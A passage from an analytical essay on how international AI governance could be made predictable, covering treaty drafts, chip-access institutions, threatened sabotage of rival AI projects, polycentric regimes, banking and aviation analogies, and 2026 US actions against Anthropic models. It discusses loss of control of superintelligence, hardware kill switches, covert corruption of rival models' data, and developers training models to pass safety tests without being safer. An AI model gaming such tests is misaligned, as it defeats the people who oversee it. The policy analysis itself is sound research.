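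A state accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, demand the surrender of chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware. A member could also take Protective Actions on its own if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. It would have to announce its purpose and stop once the threat had gone. The other members would promise not to retaliate against measured action, and the Council would review it afterwards.

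For most countries, the United States and China would jointly make the final decisions, much like a single authority. If they suspected Brazil of a breach, the two governments would decide whether to inspect it, whether it was guilty and what should follow. They could also amend the agreement without Brazil's consent.

If the suspect were the United States or China, no one could make a final ruling. An inspection at short notice requires consensus in the Council, so the accused could block it, and apparently also any finding against itself. The accuser would have to rely on its own spies and weapons. Scher and colleagues plan for this. They want both powers to run independent checks, and they accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. Even so, the draft leaves the consequences of a breach least certain in the dispute that matters most.

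The two governments could adopt these measures in stages. In one hypothetical path, they would start with a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential information about their most important systems every year and announce large training runs in advance. Next they would test verification methods and negotiate the caps, which would take effect only with the formal agreement.

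Starting with low stakes makes sense in a repeated game, because each side can learn how the other behaves before it risks much. But AI development would continue during the early stages, and Scher and colleagues warn against delay. A cautious start could make inspection harder, because once a model is dangerous merely to run, inspectors have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones. The plan would also mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

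### Four institutions built on access to chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024; online July 2025) proposes a less drastic arrangement that would let companies keep developing frontier models under supervision. It combines four institutions, and the main reward for taking part in each is access to the newest AI chips.

| Institution | What it would do | Question it mainly answers | Who would have the last word |
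|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Make companies report and assess training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, and perhaps later seek approval for them | Which rule applies? | The national government |
| International AI Agency | Set common safeguards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI | Will others comply? | The agency on whether a country complies, though it could not compel one |
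| Secure Chips Agreement | Stop exports of the newest chips in large numbers to countries that fail the agency's safeguards | What follows a breach? | The exporting countries |
| Allied public-private project | Bring the largest training runs of the United States, its allies and their companies into one programme | Which rule applies to the largest runs? | The US government |

The agency and the chips agreement would work as a pair, like the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of that treaty may not export nuclear material to states that lack the agency's safeguards. Belfield thinks chips may be even easier to control. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, lists goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Countries also can't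 stockpile chips for long, because new generations soon make them uncompetitive.

This scheme is least clear about how long the rules would last and how they might change. Belfield expects the institutions to grow step by step over years or decades. The atomic agency settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. A company could foresee that supervision would become stricter, but not when. Belfield acknowledges that the scheme also depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous numbers of chips.

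China would probably not be a member. Belfield expects an agency of American allies, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to American export controls and fear of Chinese espionage. A Dutch or Japanese company might then find its rules quite predictable, but a defence planner in Washington or Beijing would know little more about the main rival than before.

The allied project is meant to reduce this uncertainty somewhat. An American leader could secretly plan a surprise attack using advanced AI, but would find it much harder to involve a group of allies and companies without China noticing. The project would also produce records of its training runs and safety tests, and the partners could show China edited versions. Belfield hopes this could eventually lead to monitoring like that used in arms control.

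But the partners would have little formal power. Belfield expects the United States to consult them and then decide, because a vote could end in deadlock or go against it. Their main protection would be that they could leave and take their money, talent or chip-making equipment with them. The plan therefore depends on the kind of dominant state that Keohane hoped the world could do without.

### What could stand behind a treaty

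Economic sanctions are the most familiar penalty. The United Nations imposed them several times on Iran, and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. But North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Sanctions would be even weaker against the United States or China, since both can veto measures in the UN Security Council and few countries can afford to stop trading with either. Even severe sanctions take time to do economic damage, and a power that expected a permanent lead in AI could decide to endure them.

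Refusing to sell chips to an offender is more precise, but it doesn't disable the chips the offender already has. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day. One run of that size would hardly decide a race, but it shows how much a cheater could do before an embargo had any effect. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. And the United States and its allies control most of the supply chain, so the penalty works mainly against other states.

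Shared control over the hardware could work much faster. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, and chips that would slow down or stop without a regularly renewed certificate. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let China and the United States permanently shut down each other's clusters. They also suggest placing important clusters in other countries, whose governments could seize them if an owner left the treaty. In the repeated game, these measures could bring *k* close to zero once a breach was known, leaving a cheater little time to build a permanent lead.

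The technology isn't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable state would take two to five years, and they leave mutual switches out of their draft. A government might also use a switch when no one has breached the treaty, for example in a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs. A bank that ran its services on the affected chips would then depend on relations between two governments. Requiring several governments to agree before anyone could use the switch would reduce the risk of misuse, but it would also make punishment slower and less certain.

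### Threatened sabotage

States could also threaten to sabotage a dangerous project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If one state races towards superintelligence, it may lose control of the system, which endangers everyone, or keep control of it, in which case it could dominate its rivals. Either way, the rivals have a reason to stop it. If every state knows this, none should expect to finish such a project, which should deter them all from starting.

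Attacks on a rival state's AI project could escalate in stages. Spies first find out what the rival is doing. Insiders or hackers may then secretly corrupt its data or its model. If that fails, open cyberattacks could disable the cooling or power supply of a data centre. Missile strikes could follow and, in the worst case, wider hostilities. A state could try to protect its chips by burying them, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

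The threat of sabotage can deter racing where the repeated game fails, because sabotage can come before a lead becomes permanent. If a power races alone and successful sabotage would reduce its payoff from 5 to 0, racing is worth less than the 3 from restraint once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds 40 per cent. The threat would work even if the powers played only once, provided that carrying it out did not reduce the saboteur's own payoff too much.

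Hendrycks and colleagues believe this deterrent already exists and needs no long negotiations. They expect states to break any treaty that has no threat of force behind it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) more cautiously describes threatened sabotage as a possible default. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of the German bomb project in the Second World War and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran was far weaker than its attackers. A closer precedent for a peacetime contest between great powers is China's nuclear programme, which the United States seriously considered crippling in the early 1960s. The United States did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

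### How threats can make a crisis less predictable

Under nuclear deterrence, each side knows roughly what would provoke retaliation, because a missile attack is hard to mistake for anything else. But a dangerous AI project differs from an ordinary one by degree. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to disable any project it believes to be an unacceptable risk. To know which rule applies, a developer would then have to guess what a foreign intelligence service believes.

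Secret sabotage is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary fault, because training runs often go wrong by themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as useful cover for an attacker. But a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault learns nothing from the punishment, and one that wrongly suspects sabotage may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

Even a small error rate matters over time. Suppose each of two powers has a 5 per cent chance every year of mistaking an innocent project for a forbidden one. Over ten years, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 64 per cent. Not every mistake would lead to an attack, but neither side could tell in advance which ones would.

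Matters might get worse if developers learned to resist hackers and saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the deterrent would then rest on missile strikes alone, making the situation dangerously unstable. A state that discovered a forbidden project would have to accept it or start a war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* likewise argues that stability depends on each side being able to see and sabotage the other's projects. A state that expected to lose either ability might attack while it still could.

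Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that rivals could misread an attack. They want states to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, admit inspectors and perhaps install joint off-switches. They also favour formal understandings not to fortify data centres, similar to the superpowers' 1972 agreement to limit missile defences. Most of these remedies are agreements between rivals, so although states may be able to begin sabotage without a treaty, keeping the situation stable seems to require much of what a treaty would contain.

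A treaty could make the threat more predictable by stating what would provoke it. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP is clearer than a rival's sense of danger, and a five-day period for explanations gives an accused government some chance to correct a mistake. The treaty could do less about what happens after an attack. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would promise not to retaliate against an attack that was a measured response to a real threat. A government whose data centre had just been bombed would have to decide whether to keep that promise before the Council had reviewed the evidence.

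## The case for many overlapping authorities

Supporters of polycentric governance ask how much order can develop before Washington and Beijing agree to a treaty or obey a single authority. Their theory comes from a dispute about American cities. In the 1950s, many scholars considered the large number of governments in each metropolitan area chaotic and wanted to merge them. In 1961, the political scientist Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues replied that these governments might behave coherently and predictably if they took account of each other, made contracts and had somewhere to take their disputes.

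His wife, Elinor Ostrom, helped to test this idea on police forces. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she reports that her team never found a large department that gave citizens better direct service than smaller ones in the same area. In a study of 80 metropolitan areas, the departments had mostly divided up the work, despite a map that looked confusing, and two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people.

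The Ostroms thought that many authorities work well together only under certain conditions. In *Polycentricity*, Vincent Ostrom (1972) set three conditions for efficiency: units of government must match the scale of the problems they handle, be able to act together when all of them would benefit, and have some means of settling conflicts. He also admitted that the 1961 article had neglected general rules, without which independent units cannot adjust to each other. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, include such rules in the definition: the many centres operate under "an overarching set of rules".

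Vincent Ostrom also answered Hobbes, who thought that whoever makes and enforces the law must stand above it. Ostrom pointed out that nobody can hold such a ruler to a promise. Under the American constitution, by contrast, courts, legislatures and executives can block one another, so some officials can enforce the rules against others. This is a serious argument for polycentric governance, because people making plans need to predict the enforcer's behavior as well as everyone else's.

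But the police departments had American courts above them, and countries have no comparable courts above them. Ostrom's best evidence that courts are not always necessary comes from merchants, who often set up their own arbitration when it costs less than going to court. Merchants who want to keep trading have a reason to accept a ruling they dislike, but a government that expects to win a permanent lead in AI may have no such reason.

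### Which conditions frontier AI meets

*The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (Dietz, Ostrom and Stern, 2003) gives a longer list of favourable conditions, drawn from research on fisheries, forests and other shared resources. Frontier AI meets few of them in full. The paper also compares two fisheries in Maine. Lobster fishers helped to shape their own rules and largely obeyed them. Compliance was relatively low in the fishery for cod and similar fish, where officials imposed rules based on models that the fishers didn't believe.

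| What makes shared rules easier to keep | Does frontier AI have it? |
|---|---|
| Cheap monitoring | Partly. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a more efficient training method is easy to hide. |
| Moderate change | No. Developers need much less computation each year to reach a given ability. |
| Frequent contact and trust | Partly. Researchers move between American companies, but have less contact with Chinese ones. |
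| Low-cost exclusion of outsiders | Partly. Few firms can make advanced chips, but anyone can copy a model once its developer has published it. |
| Users who support enforcement | Partly. Some developers have promised access to outside evaluators, but none has said which outsider could stop a project. |

Vincent Ostrom's conditions are no easier to meet. Companies and governments cooperate on AI, but no public body operates at the worldwide scale of the gravest risks, and no court can settle a dispute between the two leading powers. Dietz and colleagues note that few settings satisfy every condition on their list, and that good institutions can make up for some of the missing ones. AI's speed of change is probably the hardest problem to make up for. Many successful local institutions had generations to adjust their rules, and such institutions often fail when conditions change fast.

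### Acting before there is a treaty

Elinor Ostrom thought a polycentric approach could also help with climate change. By 2010 the mayors of more than 1,000 American cities had promised to cut emissions without waiting for a global treaty. They had local reasons to act, since insulation lowers heating bills and less traffic means cleaner air. In an earlier paper, *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Ostrom argued that policies adopted only at the global scale were unlikely to create enough trust among citizens and firms. She still considered a treaty a necessary part of the long-term solution.

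AI safety may bring local benefits too. A hospital is more willing to use a diagnostic system if it can show who checked the system and who could have stopped it. *Who Can Say No?* builds a strategy on this incentive. Hospitals and banks can refuse to buy from a developer that doesn't answer these questions, investors can refuse to hold its shares, and legislatures can attach the same questions to defence budgets. This would put pressure on a developer in any country where it wanted customers or capital, without a treaty.

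However, buyers pay mainly for what a system does in their own business. A hospital has good reason to pay for accurate diagnoses, but much less to pay for preventing the theft of a model that someone might use in a war. A secret military project has no customers to lose. *Who Can Say No?* also concedes that contracts bind only those who sign them. A company facing a costly halt could withdraw from its contracts or move the work abroad, so durable oversight would need legislation.

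Climate policy shows how private checks can go wrong. Ostrom cites a study of 93 projects that were meant to earn credits for reducing emissions. In most cases, the consultants who approved them lacked the necessary knowledge. Some makers of refrigerants could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying HFC-23, a by-product, as from selling the refrigerants themselves, so they had a reason to produce more HFC-23. AI developers who have to pass a particular test might likewise train their models to pass it without making them safer.

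Overlapping authorities can also leave gaps. Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack disables the safety controls of a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses. The cybersecurity agency, the health ministry, the developer and the cloud provider might each expect another to act first. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* argues that current company policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect planning a joint response in case prevention fails.

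Its remedy is a registry run by a public authority. Independent experts would write scenarios like the one above. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would compare the plans, look for gaps and clashes, and organise exercises. Participants might post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act as promised. The scheme addresses what happens after a breach, which a list of safety standards leaves open.

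There are partial precedents. The International Health Regulations require governments to report dangerous outbreaks within a fixed time, and the International Atomic Energy Agency supplies a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so that officials don't have to argue about words during an emergency. But a registry depends on developers being candid, and Chinese developers would be as unlikely to file their real crisis plans with an American agency as American developers would be with a Chinese one.

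### Standards and access to markets

Shared technical standards can make conduct predictable without an enforcer if everyone gains by using the same standard. A manufacturer that chooses an unusual plug loses customers, so nobody needs to punish it. Standard formats for reporting AI incidents might spread this way. Safety standards, however, need a penalty, because a developer that skips an expensive test may gain an advantage over those that run it. Regulators in a large market can impose that penalty by barring products that fail to comply.

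Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) extend this idea to whole countries in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states, leaving each state to license and supervise its own companies. It would work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for national oversight of civilian AI.
2. The organisation checks whether each country's laws and regulators meet them.
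3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries.
4. Certified countries also stop selling them specialised chips and other inputs.

The organisation could make both trade measures a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading freely with outsiders would risk losing its own certification. The scheme borrows from the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and efforts against money laundering. It needs a central organisation, but each government keeps control of its own market and companies.

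The threat would work only if certified countries bought a large enough share of a country's exports. Suppose lax rules are worth 10 a year to a country because they attract developers, and losing all its foreign markets would cost it 30. If certified countries buy a share *s* of its exports, staying out costs it 30*s*, so it gains by joining once *s* exceeds one third. The first few members would therefore put little pressure on anyone, but each new member would raise the cost of staying out.

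A country with a huge home market has less to lose from the ban. If losing every foreign market would cost it only 12, joining is worthwhile only when certified countries buy more than 83 per cent of its exports. The United States and China are the obvious examples, and if both stayed out, *s* might remain too low to persuade others. Members would also have to work out which imports depended on uncertified AI, which becomes harder as more firms use AI in design, accounting and logistics. They might also hesitate to enforce the ban against an important supplier, because doing so would hurt their own consumers.

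### Recognising tests and repeating them

Companies could plan more easily if every country accepted one country's safety test. But safety may improve if several countries test the same system, because one may catch what another missed. Suppose three national institutes test independently, and each misses a dangerous fault 20 per cent of the time and wrongly fails a safe system 10 per cent of the time. All three would miss a dangerous fault only 0.8 per cent of the time, but at least one would wrongly fail a safe system about 27 per cent of the time.

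| Approval needed for release | Chance that a dangerous system passes | Chance that a safe system fails |
|---|---|---|
| One institute, chosen in advance | 20% | 10% |
| Any one of the three | 48.8% | 0.1% |
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Any two of the three | 10.4% | 2.8% |

If the three institutes recognise each other's approvals, and a developer may try them one after another, almost half of the dangerous systems get through. The common objection that companies will choose the most lenient forum therefore applies even though the institutes here are equally strict. Requiring all three to approve stops nearly every dangerous system, but the maker of a safe one can't count on being allowed to sell it. Requiring any two to approve stops more dangerous systems than a single institute would, and also lets more safe ones through.

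These gains depend on the institutes making different mistakes. If they all use the same test, buyers may learn little more from three approvals than from one. So the shared standards that make results comparable can also weaken the protection that comes from repeating the work.

Canada's northern cod fishery shows the risk of relying on one judgement. According to Dietz and colleagues, government scientists treated several distinct populations as a single stock. They gave little weight to inshore fishers, who were catching ever-smaller fish and doubted the official estimates. The government set generous limits and the fishery collapsed. Dietz and colleagues therefore favour redundant institutions at several levels, even where they look inefficient. They add that people who are good at evading rules may find several kinds of rule harder to get round than one.

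### The record of other regimes

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) compared centralised and fragmented regimes in trade, the environment and security. They did not conclude that either was better overall, because the evidence on their six points was mixed.

Their best argument for centralisation is that it can give an institution political power. The World Trade Organization (WTO) made equal treatment of members a basic rule of trade, and its influence spread so far that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade restrictions for fear of breaking its rules. Those rules might also hinder Trager and colleagues' import bans. No environmental body has similar authority over the many environmental treaties. As a result, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged companies to adopt hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse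 gases. Governments took decades to correct this, and companies that had followed the ozone rules in good faith came into conflict with climate policy.

Coordination can also develop from the bottom up. The WTO grew out of an earlier trade agreement and many regional, bilateral and sectoral ones, but this took decades. While authority is fragmented, governments have to attend many meetings and file many reports, and poorer countries and civil society groups may be unable to keep up.

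One argument against centralisation is that it can be slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The negotiations that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to achieve a 38 per cent cut. Central institutions can also be hard to reform and vulnerable to outside influence. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform its own procedures in the 1990s, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Lobbying is easier when there is only one body to win over, although a rich company can afford to send people to every forum.

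Agreements also face a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval, but the United States still left. When governance is fragmented, reluctant countries can join a smaller agreement. The Asia-Pacific Partnership on climate, for example, obtained non-binding commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind.

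States also choose the forums that suit them. Rich countries resisted attempts to address intellectual property in the UN's trade and development body, and moved it to a specialist agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Weaker parties can do this too. Campaigners against landmines gave up on a slow UN process and helped to create the separate Ottawa Treaty. The United States, Russia and China did not join, so the rules changed mainly for countries that were already willing.

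On this record, a central body gives planners more certainty about which rule applies, but many bodies are better on how soon there will be a rule at all. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed central institution could be worse than fragmentation. They also suspect that the WTO's strength simply reflected American support. Events bear this out, since the WTO's appeal court stopped functioning in December 2019 after the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges.

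### A balance among AI powers

A polycentric order lasts only while no centre can overrule the rest. Suppose three AI powers have 40, 35 and 25 per cent of the world's relevant capability. If the largest tries to dominate, the other two together outweigh it by 60 to 40. They also have reason to protect each other, because the middle power would face the largest alone if the smallest fell. But a leader with 55 per cent could defeat both. The balance also fails if one power can win before the others join forces, which is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the time needed for attack and defence.

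Supporters of a world with several advanced AI systems also argue that if different teams build the systems in different ways, at least one is more likely to be trustworthy, and people could side with it against the others. But this variety also raises the chance that at least one is dangerous. A balance of power protects against a system that must defeat its rivals before it can do great harm, but it protects much less against one that could release an engineered disease on its own.

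### Bank rules that no one has to adopt

International banking has worked for decades with rules that lack legal force. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, who agree on matters such as how much capital a bank should hold against losses. Under the Committee's charter, its decisions are not legally binding, so each member has to write them into its own law. Since 2012, teams drawn from other members have compared each member's regulations with the agreed text, and the Committee publishes a grade.

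The grades have had some effect. Several members, including Switzerland, corrected their rules during their assessments. But large members can ignore a bad grade. In 2014 the assessors found the European Union "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades. One reason was that EU law exempted banks from holding capital against certain risks in derivatives contracts with ordinary companies, an exemption the EU kept despite the grade.

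Timing has been even less predictable. In December 2017 the Committee completed a major set of reforms that members were to apply from January 2022, a date it later moved to January 2023 because of the pandemic. The EU applied most of them in January 2025. Britain postponed its version to January 2027. American regulators published a draft in July 2023, met fierce opposition from banks, and by September 2024 were planning to rewrite it. A bank that read the agreement in 2017 could foresee what kind of rules were coming, but it could easily have misjudged their timing by several years and been wrong about important details.

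Adopting good rules may not be enough. *Who Can Say No?* notes that the Swiss supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years, yet never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Published assessments of AI laws would miss such failures unless the assessors also examined how regulators used those laws.

### Aviation rules with declared exceptions

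In aviation, states handle disagreement more openly. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), whose Council adopts technical standards. A state that finds a standard impracticable may depart from it but must notify ICAO. When the Council amends a standard, a state that won't follow the change has 60 days to give notice, and ICAO must then inform the other members. The Convention allows no such exceptions to the rules for flying over the high seas, where no state has sovereignty and aircraft from many countries fly.

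International aviation rules are predictable without being uniform because countries may depart from shared standards if they declare the differences. An airline can look up how a country's practice differs and train its pilots accordingly. The system works less well when governments fail to file their differences, as many do. An AI agreement could likewise let states vary their testing rules if they declared the changes, while allowing no exceptions to the rules on a few dangers that cross borders.

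The Convention also requires members to accept each other's certificates for aircraft and crews, provided the country of registration meets the minimum standards. ICAO audits national regulators, and some governments make their own checks. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that Mexico's oversight fell short. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, after Mexico had made improvements. The case is close to what Trager and colleagues propose, because the penalty was based on a judgement about the country's regulator, and access to a valuable market gave Mexico a reason to respond.

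The Boeing 737 MAX shows both the value and the drawback of having several authorities. The American regulator had let Boeing check much of its own work, other countries had relied on the American certificate, and two crashes killed 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and the EU within two, while the United States waited until the third day. The regulators then decided separately when it was safe to fly again. The United States cleared it in November 2020 and the EU in January 2021, but Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights until January 2023. Boeing could not have used any one of these decisions to predict the others.

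Aviation has two advantages that AI lacks. A crash is obvious, whereas experts may disagree about whether an AI system has come close to disaster. An international airline also needs permission to land abroad, while an AI developer with enough customers at home can do without foreign approval. The Chicago Convention excludes military aircraft, and Trager and colleagues' scheme excludes military AI. Such rules could help aircraft makers and software companies predict what other countries will allow, but they would give defence planners very little information about what a rival is building.

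## Would a single authority be predictable?

Hobbes wanted a sovereign so that people could rely on each other, but they also have to rely on the sovereign. Vincent Ostrom objected that nobody can hold such a ruler to a promise. The economics paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives a more exact version of this objection, which applies even to a ruler who means well. It shows that a government free to choose the best policy at every moment can get worse results than one that has committed to rules in advance.

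### A promise worth breaking

Suppose a world authority wants companies to build data centres and promises them light rules. A developer is considering the same hypothetical data centre as before, which costs $10bn and is worth $18bn to the developer under light rules or $6bn under strict ones. The authority values the finished centre at $5bn under light rules and $7bn under strict ones, because strict rules add some safety and the building can't be moved. If nobody builds it, the authority gets nothing.

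Before construction, the authority sincerely prefers light rules, since nobody will build under strict ones. Once the centre is built, the authority gains $2bn by tightening them. The developer foresees this and expects the centre to be worth only $6bn, so it doesn't build, and the authority loses the $5bn it could have had. Waiting a year to see the rules, which helped the firm in the earlier example, is useless here because the authority has no reason to tighten them until somebody has built.

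Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The policy that was best when the authority announced it is no longer best when it is time to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott stressed that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. An official may weigh the whole future carefully, but by the time she decides, investors have already acted on what they expected her to do, so she has no reason to consider how those expectations affected their choices. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, finds it surprising that the problem arises even in a society where all households have the same tastes.

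It can also make a government too lenient. In one of Kydland and Prescott's examples, a government would rather have no houses on a flood plain, but once people live there it will pay for dams to protect them. People who foresee the dams build the houses. An AI authority might threaten to ban any model that a developer released without testing. If hundreds of hospitals depended on such a model, a ban would hurt their patients, and the authority might approve the model after all. Developers who expected this would release their models before testing them.

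A good reputation is one remedy. Suppose a new developer arrives every year, and none will build once the authority has broken its word. Keeping the promise brings the authority $5bn a year, while breaking it brings $7bn once and nothing afterwards. If *d* is again the weight it puts on the next year relative to this one, keeping the promise is worth at least as much as breaking it when 5 / (1 − *d*) is at least 7. This requires a *d* of about 0.29 or more, so even a fairly impatient authority would keep its promise.

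### Lenders and the English crown

However, North and Weingast (1989) observe in *Constitutions and Commitment* that rulers have seldom made their promises believable by good behaviour alone. A king whose survival depended on winning a war cared little about next year's loans, so he was most likely to default when he most needed money. A ruler might also stop needing the people he had made promises to. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale.

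Both dangers could arise with AI. An authority that feared for its own survival would care little about next year's data centres, and one that owned a superintelligent system might no longer need outside developers.

North and Weingast's main case is the English crown's dealings with its lenders. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. He paid the interest at the end of the year but kept the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent, and repaid nothing until 1628.

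In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. From then on, the crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of loans or taxes, and Parliament represented many of the crown's lenders. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. The Bank of England, founded in 1694, managed the government's loans and would have had to stop payments if the government stopped paying it interest.

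Government debt grew from about £1m in 1688 to nearly £17m (roughly 40 per cent of national output) in 1697, while England fought a war with France. Interest on the government's long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 per cent by the end of the decade, and to 3 per cent in the 1730s. Heavy borrowing would normally raise interest rates, so North and Weingast infer that lenders had come to see the government as a much safer borrower.

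Parliament could have started cheating lenders itself, but North and Weingast think the division of power prevented this. Only the crown could propose spending, only Parliament could grant the money, and independent courts protected private rights, so a promise was safe unless everyone with a veto wanted to break it.

Other economic historians doubt that lenders noticed the difference. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that British interest rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates also moved with Dutch ones, which suggests that some of the later fall had little to do with Britain's constitution. Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. Sussman and Yafeh concluded that financial markets do not reward institutional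 reforms in the short run.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that interest rates are the wrong measure of lenders' trust. Lenders who distrust a ruler mainly lend less rather than charge more, because a higher rate would make default more tempting. England's long-term funded debt did grow abruptly, from none before 1693 to £29.6m by 1715. The war gave the government a reason to borrow, but it doesn't explain why lenders were willing to lend.

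Cox also emphasises another reform: Parliament began to grant taxes for only a few months or years at a time, so the king had to keep coming back for more. Cox estimates that the revenue Parliament could threaten to end, discounted for delay, was worth about 7 per cent of James II's annual income and 69 per cent of William and Mary's.

Interest rates from the early 1690s are awkward for the whole theory. Cox cites figures from the historian Stephan Epstein showing that England paid 10 per cent on short-term loans, while France, an absolute monarchy, paid 5 per cent on long-term ones. Cox argues this was because continental kings controlled their own taxes and could raise them to repay a debt, whereas an English king had to bargain with Parliament first.

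Concentrated power helps an authority keep promises that require action, such as raising money or punishing an offender, while divided power helps it keep promises that require only restraint, such as leaving a rule alone. A developer with a new data centre mostly wants restraint, so it gains from an authority that can't change the rules without the consent of others. A defence planner who wants the authority to stop a rival's secret project might prefer one that can act alone.

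### The American model releases of 2026

Events in the United States in 2026 show how discretion looks to the companies subject to it. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had powerful hacking abilities. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), the order set out a voluntary framework for the government to review certain advanced models for up to 30 days. One clause stated that the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

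On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied to foreigners both inside and outside the United States, and Fortune (2026) reported that it included Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government did not publish the directive, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) relied on the company's description of it.

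Two weeks later, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that such a process should not "become the long-term default". On June 30 Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted its controls (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026), and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

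The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but refused to make it public. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the legal journal Lawfare in October, notes that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The law firm Paul, Weiss had warned in July that the benchmarks for deciding coverage might stay secret because they would be classified.

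The Center for American Progress often criticizes Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, also describes the system as involuntary licensing in practice.

The companies' compliance was predictable. Anthropic withdrew its models and OpenAI limited its release, much as Hobbes would have expected of companies facing a government with real power over them. But a company building a product on Fable could not have known on June 11 that it would lose the model the next day, or on June 13 that it would have it back in less than three weeks. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cites a Politico report that firms had relied heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, and that some now longed for the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured. Those firms may have preferred a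 stricter written rule to a lighter one that officials might suspend.

In Kydland and Prescott's theory of time inconsistency, a government breaks its promise even though it has learned nothing new. The June 12 order is not a clear case of this, because officials may have discovered a danger and acted on it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the order apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Transformer objects that officials acted without any formal test or agreed threshold. Without one, a developer cannot check beforehand whether officials will act against its own model.

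### Central bodies with tied hands

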